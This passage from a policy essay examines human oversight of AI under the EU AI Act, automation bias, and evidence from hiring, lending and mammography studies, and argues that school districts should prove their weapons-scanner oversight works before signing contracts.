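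The Commission's draft answers another part of Green's criticism. Under the AI Act, a company can't keep a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and high-risk systems must meet requirements for both accuracy and oversight. If authorities enforce both, a company can't use a human reviewer to excuse a poor detector. This doesn't help with scanners outside the high-risk class.

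It is more doubtful whether awareness of automation bias protects people from it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, although the bias also depends on the workplace. Evolv, for example, could warn every searcher about over-trust, but it can't give a school enough staff to search without rushing.

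In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They reported that participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A single biased recommendation may look normal, and so may a silent scan that has missed a gun. The experiment is therefore more relevant to students whom the scanner clears than to those whose bags staff open.

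The Swedish mammography trial shows that human oversight can work. Radiologists using AI found more cancers and did far fewer readings. But they were specialists, a person still looked at every scan, and the researchers tested the people and the software together before recommending the change.

Green would require something similar of governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. A school district would present the results of its site tests and covert tests as evidence to the school board before the board signs a multiyear contract. The board could discuss hit rates for particular weapons in private where the law allows, but parents should be able to learn how many tests the district ran, how often the searchers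 failed and who will search their children.
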